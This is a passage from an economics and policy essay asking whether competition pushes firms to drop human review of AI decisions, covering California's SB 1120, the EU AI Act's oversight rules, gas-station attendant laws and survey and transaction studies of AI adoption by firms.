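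A clinician who signs whatever the AI proposes would defeat the law's purpose. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, which would cost $15,000 at $150 an hour. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million.

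SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, but it lets regulators inspect the AI tools. Insurers' computer records could show how long clinicians spend on each case. The law protects careful insurers from careless competitors only if someone checks those records.

SB 1120 also doesn't protect many patients. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover well over half of US workers with insurance through their jobs. An employer whose insurer raises premiums because of SB 1120 could switch to such a plan, but the employer would then bear the risk of large medical bills. The federal government might also weaken the law directly. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

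### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires less of the human than California law does. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

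Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. Otherwise, one trained employee could oversee thousands of decisions a day, which resembles the monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor favor. Firms can comply with anything from a few spot checks to a full department, so their control costs can differ widely.

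The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on it, so the supervised insurer in the earlier examples would get no protection from Article 14. For listed uses, the Act also covers imports, because it applies to foreign firms if people in the EU use their systems' output.

In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that human oversight of a typical high-risk system would cost about €7,800 a year, out of a total compliance cost of about €29,000. Oversight of one such system would cost 0.8% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of €1 million, and 0.0008% for a firm with €1 billion. Even the smaller firm would spend well below 5% of its revenue on control, though the estimate is for a modest system and predates the final law.

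The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Meanwhile, firms can organize their work around AI without overseers, which gives more of them a reason to seek another delay.

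### When such rules last

New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline has lasted 77 years and Oregon's lasted 72, even though neither state could show that self-service is especially dangerous. A driver gains too little from repeal to campaign for it, while an attendant could lose her job. Drivers also can't easily avoid the rule, because saving 4.4 cents a gallon on a 15-gallon tank comes to 66 cents, which isn't worth a trip to another state.

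At $3 a gallon, the ban adds about 1.5% to the price of gas. If it added 30%, an average driver would pay about $590 more a year, and many would drive a long way to avoid it. A law that requires human control is therefore safest where people do a small part of the work, and it becomes harder to defend as AI gets cheaper relative to human labor.

Firms' interests are harder to predict than customers'. If competition makes insurers pass the cost of human control on to customers, it will eventually make them pass on the savings from repeal too, so an ordinary insurer has little to gain from lobbying. An insurer that expects to automate better than its rivals has much more to gain. Its rivals may want to keep the law to deny it that advantage, as New Jersey's larger stations did in 1949.

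Oregon's experience suggests another danger. If a law requires clinicians or claims handlers but too few people train for work that AI may take over, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, customers will wait longer, and repeal will seem to benefit them. A state that wants to keep such a law would have to address training and wages as well as enforcement.

It also helps if the people the law puts in charge are organized and their involvement is hard to fake. An empty pilot's seat is easy to notice, but a patient can't tell that a clinician spent only 1.2 seconds on a review. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and its members have a professional and financial interest in keeping it. No comparable profession backs Article 14, because any suitably trained employee can provide the oversight.

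## What AI adoption has done to rival firms so far

No law requires most firms that use AI to keep a person in charge. If competition is already pushing out human control, firms that adopt AI should be taking business from those that don't, and firms that let AI make the final decision should be growing fastest. Economists can now examine the first prediction with surveys, payroll records, bank transactions and the logs of an online marketplace. They have very little data to test the second, because a firm counts as an adopter whether or not a person checks the AI's work.

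### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts recent use at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five. The questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19 because of an executive order, which may affect the figures again.

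Other surveys give much higher numbers. In late 2025, when the Census figure was about 18%, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put US adoption at 78%. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains that the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a huge bank, while the Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyzes a longer Census questionnaire, finds that 57% of US adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. According to Chase (2026), most small businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 spent $50 or less that month. A firm that spends so little has probably not handed many decisions to AI.

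### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI. Yet more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. The paper converts the answers into rough percentages and estimates an average productivity gain of 0.29%, with almost no effect on employment. The Census Bureau got similar answers, with 95.7% of respondents reporting no change in employment over six months. Tabarrok notes that the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases.

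If the whole productivity gain went to the 69% of firms that use AI, they gained about 0.42% each. If that gain is treated as a cost gap in the replicator equation with λ = 1, non-users would take more than 500 years to fall from half the market to a tenth. The executives expect an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Even with a lasting gap of that size, the same decline would take about 160 years.

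Executives' forecasts about AI deserve some caution. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compared businesses' expectations with later results. By late 2025, businesses predicted fairly accurately how many of them would soon use AI, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues can't include firms that had already closed or had not yet opened. Its adoption question covers only whether a firm uses AI, not how much. Among the British firms, larger and more productive ones were more likely to use AI, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would count advantages that adopters already had as effects of AI.

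A small average effect could also hide a few firms that are pulling ahead. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, from 2016 to 2025, large US companies with the deepest AI integration had higher net profit margins than others in the same sector and year, especially outside technology. Companies at the four lower levels of integration showed no significant advantage. The paper acknowledges that companies expecting the largest benefits may have adopted AI most aggressively. Higher margins could pay for expansion later, but they don't show that these companies have taken customers from rivals. Drawing on a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) suggest that revenue may also arrive late.

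### Adopters that sold more

The largest gains were among sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built an AI system into the software they already used. The system writes product listings, edits images, suggests suppliers and helps with customer service. It costs 99 yuan a month, about $14, after a free first month. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform's records from October 2023 to July 2025 to compare adopters with similar sellers before and after adoption, focusing on firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through a 47.0% increase in orders, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. Adopters also spent less staff time on each order.

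If adopters and other sellers start with equal sales, a gap of 51.6% can open between them because adopters take customers from the others or because they find entirely new ones. The gap alone therefore does not show whether the other sellers lost business.

| | Adopters' sales | Non-adopters' sales | Adopters' market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All gains come from non-adopters | 120.5 | 79.5 | 60% |
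| All gains come from new sales | 151.6 | 100 | 60% |

Barwick and colleagues conclude that AI expanded the market rather than just moving sales between sellers. In product categories where buyers and sellers had been poorly matched, existing firms sold more, more firms entered, and sellers introduced more new products. This is good evidence against the second row of the table. But buyers who spent more in those categories may have spent less in others or on other websites. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which reports field experiments in online retail, warns that some of the gains it measured may have come from other categories or from purchases customers would have made later.

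Market shares shift by the same amount in both cases, so market selection can happen even when AI expands the market. But a non-adopter whose sales stay at 100 can remain in business with a smaller share, while one whose sales fall to 79.5 may not be able to pay its rent. So far, the Chinese non-adopters look better off than the French manufacturers whose rivals bought robots.

Gains among US small businesses were much smaller. JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) uses bank transactions from about 124,000 firms to compare those that began paying for AI regularly with others that had tried AI but did not use it regularly. Regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). That was about 4% of an average user's earlier annual revenue. If the other firms fell a further 4% behind every year,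 their share of the market would take about 56 years to fall from half to a tenth.

Expenses rose by about $31,000, and profit margins stayed roughly the same. Regular users also put a larger share of their card spending into software and digital marketing. They may therefore have grown by buying more advertising rather than by cutting costs. They could also have cut costs and passed the savings on to customers, which would be hard to see in bank records.

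The gains depended on firm age. In months 13 to 18, firms up to three years old were 6.1% ahead of the comparison group, and firms aged four to seven were 7.3% ahead. Firms aged eight or more had no statistically significant gain at any point in the 18 months. Chi Mac, a co-author of the report, suggested that older firms may have processes that make AI harder to integrate, but said this can't be tested with the data. Firms that were already doing well may also have been more willing to keep paying for AI. Because the comparison firms had also tried AI, the study doesn't measure what happened to rivals that never used it.

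### Fewer workers at small Danish adopters

Evidence from Denmark seems to point the other way. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, matches an official technology survey with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. It estimates each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measures how far the firm later departed from it. By late 2025, employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 had fallen about 11% below trend relative to similar firms that reported no AI use.

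The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. These firms were about 15% below their own trend, while large adopters stayed on theirs. Adopters had hired fewer people, especially in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but had not dismissed more.

Employment records alone can't show whether small adopters were losing to their rivals. Suppose a small firm would normally have had 20 employees and sales of $4 million, but has only 17 employees. If its sales are still $4 million, sales per employee are 18% higher and the firm may have become a lower-cost competitor. If its sales have dropped to $3.4 million, productivity hasn't changed and the firm has lost business. Economists who estimate the strength of selection from job growth, as in the US factory studies, will have the same problem if AI lets firms expand without hiring.

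Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the slowdown. A firm's managers may decide to hire less and adopt AI as part of the same plan. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, so an 18% productivity gain is unlikely to be typical.

### Losses before gains

AI may make adopters less competitive at first. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. They scored each plant by how much it relied on AI. In 2021, a plant that scored one standard deviation higher was 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for size, industry, management and equipment. When they followed the same firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a productivity loss of about 2%.

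Their third method gives a much larger loss of 44%. It relies on plants that used more AI because they had enough staff with AI skills, and it applies only to plants whose AI use depended on having such staff, about 3% of the sample. The estimate is so large that its exact size deserves little weight, but its direction agrees with the other estimates.

Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 grew faster in employment, sales and labor productivity over those four years. Leaving out firms that closed could make AI look better than it was. For example, if 10 of 100 equal-sized adopters close and the rest grow by 5%, the group as a whole shrinks by 5.5%.

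If costs rise before they fall, selection initially favors firms that wait. They can watch their rivals' experiments and copy whatever works, like the imitators in Nelson and Winter's simulations. Waiting is riskier if the gains take years to arrive, because a late adopter will face its own losses just as its rivals pull ahead. But an adopter with little money may close before its investment would have paid off.

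Older plants suffered most of the losses. At plants at least 25 years old, greater use of AI led managers to abandon practices that had worked well, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures. McElheran and colleagues estimate that the loss of these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' lost productivity. The result suggests that AI adoption can push workers out of a firm's decisions even where their involvement was profitable, although reviewing performance figures is not the same as having the power to overrule an AI system.

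### Selection or imitation?

AI use among surveyed Danish firms rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. Existing firms must have adopted AI in large numbers. Closures alone could have produced this increase only if about 77% of non-users had shut down while every user stayed open, which would have caused a collapse in Danish employment that did not happen.

New firms also contribute to the rise in AI adoption. Lichtenberg reports that 6.5% of US small businesses founded in 2025 paid for AI in their first month, compared with 1.2% of those founded in 2019. Among all the small businesses that the JPMorganChase Institute tracks, the share paying for AI rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025. If newcomers replaced 10% of firms each year and 20% of them paid for AI, turnover would explain about 4 points of the 12.5-point increase, and established firms would account for most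 of the rest.

It is harder to tell whether established firms copied their rivals or decided on their own to try AI. A Chinese seller can subscribe for $14 a month without knowing what its competitors do. Profits alone probably don't explain the spread of AI in Denmark, since many adopters had yet to make money from it. Some managers may be copying successful firms without knowing why those firms succeeded, as Alchian described.

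The sales data show some signs of selection. On the Chinese platform, adopters grew relative to similar sellers, and in the United States, younger firms that used AI regularly grew faster than their comparison group. The age pattern also matters for imitation, because if an old firm can buy the same AI as a young one but can't get the same growth from it, adoption won't close the gap. This partly supports Schreiber's argument that old insurers will find it hard to catch up, although the evidence comes from small businesses in many industries.

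Established firms can benefit when AI enters their market. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examines an online marketplace where creators take orders from customers. After generative AI arrived, orders and total revenue rose and average prices fell. Existing creators kept most of the market and most of the benefits. Because these creators could also use AI, the results don't show that non-adopters generally lost business.

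Evidence on closures is much weaker than evidence on growth. These studies don't report a higher closure rate among firms without AI as a main result. The productivity gains that executives report are probably too small for a difference to show up. At the rate estimated for US factories, a 0.42% productivity disadvantage would cause about two extra closures a year among 10,000 firms, which most surveys would miss. The effect could become much larger if the productivity gap grew.

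So far, AI adoption looks more like firms changing how they operate than like market selection, though there has been some selection in favor of young and small adopters. None of this evidence yet shows selection against human control.

### Adoption is not the same as giving up control

Suppose AI adopters grow by 10% a year and other firms by 4%. Half of the adopters' business is at firms where people approve the AI's decisions, and half is at firms where they don't. The supervised adopters could be growing by 8% and the automated ones by 12%, or the other way around. The average is 10% in both cases, so a study of adoption can't show whether human control helps or hurts a firm's growth.

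*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a Census questionnaire that covers AI use in 15 business functions, staff training, workflow changes and reasons for not using AI. A slide in Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* says about one in four firms uses AI to replace workers' tasks. That must mean one in four AI users, since fewer than a fifth of all firms used AI at the time. Such data don't show whether people still make a firm's decisions. A firm can let AI draft every claims decision and still have a person make it, or leave most tasks to people and let AI make one important decision alone.

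The closest survey evidence comes from workers at small US businesses. Of those who use AI, 64% use it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarizing, and only 6% say they use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, according to the U.S. Chamber Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI, most to boost productivity*. However, workers may not know which decisions their employers have automated elsewhere.

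The 6% can still give a rough idea of how much pressure supervised firms face. If it applied to the 24.6% of US businesses that use AI, about 1.5% of all businesses would have such workflows. If those businesses also held 1.5% of sales, a supervised firm with a 5% control cost would lose less than 0.1% of the price in a market that isn't growing, though a large automated firm could change this quickly.

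A firm's policy may also differ from what it does for a particular customer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models competition between law firms and separates a firm's adoption of AI from its permission to use it on a given case, which a client can refuse. In the model, a challenger that uses AI can win work from a more expensive firm, though the expensive firm can keep its lawyers just as busy if the whole market grows. Insurers could similarly let AI settle small claims alone while people decide large ones, so classifying each firm with a single yes or no would hide most of the variation.

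No dataset yet links the costs, sales and survival of a broad sample of firms to who approves their AI output and whether that person can change it. The Chinese platform's logs show which AI functions each seller used and how its sales changed, but not whether a person checked a product description before it went online.

To fill the gap, researchers would have to ask firms what share of AI proposals take effect only after a person approves them, how long each review lasts, and how often the reviewer changes the result. Few changes could mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are careless. An insurer could tell the two apart by adding claims with known errors to the queue and counting how many errors its handlers catch. Repeating the survey every year at the same firms would show whether firms that began with human control lost market share while keeping it, or gave up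 human control and stayed in business.
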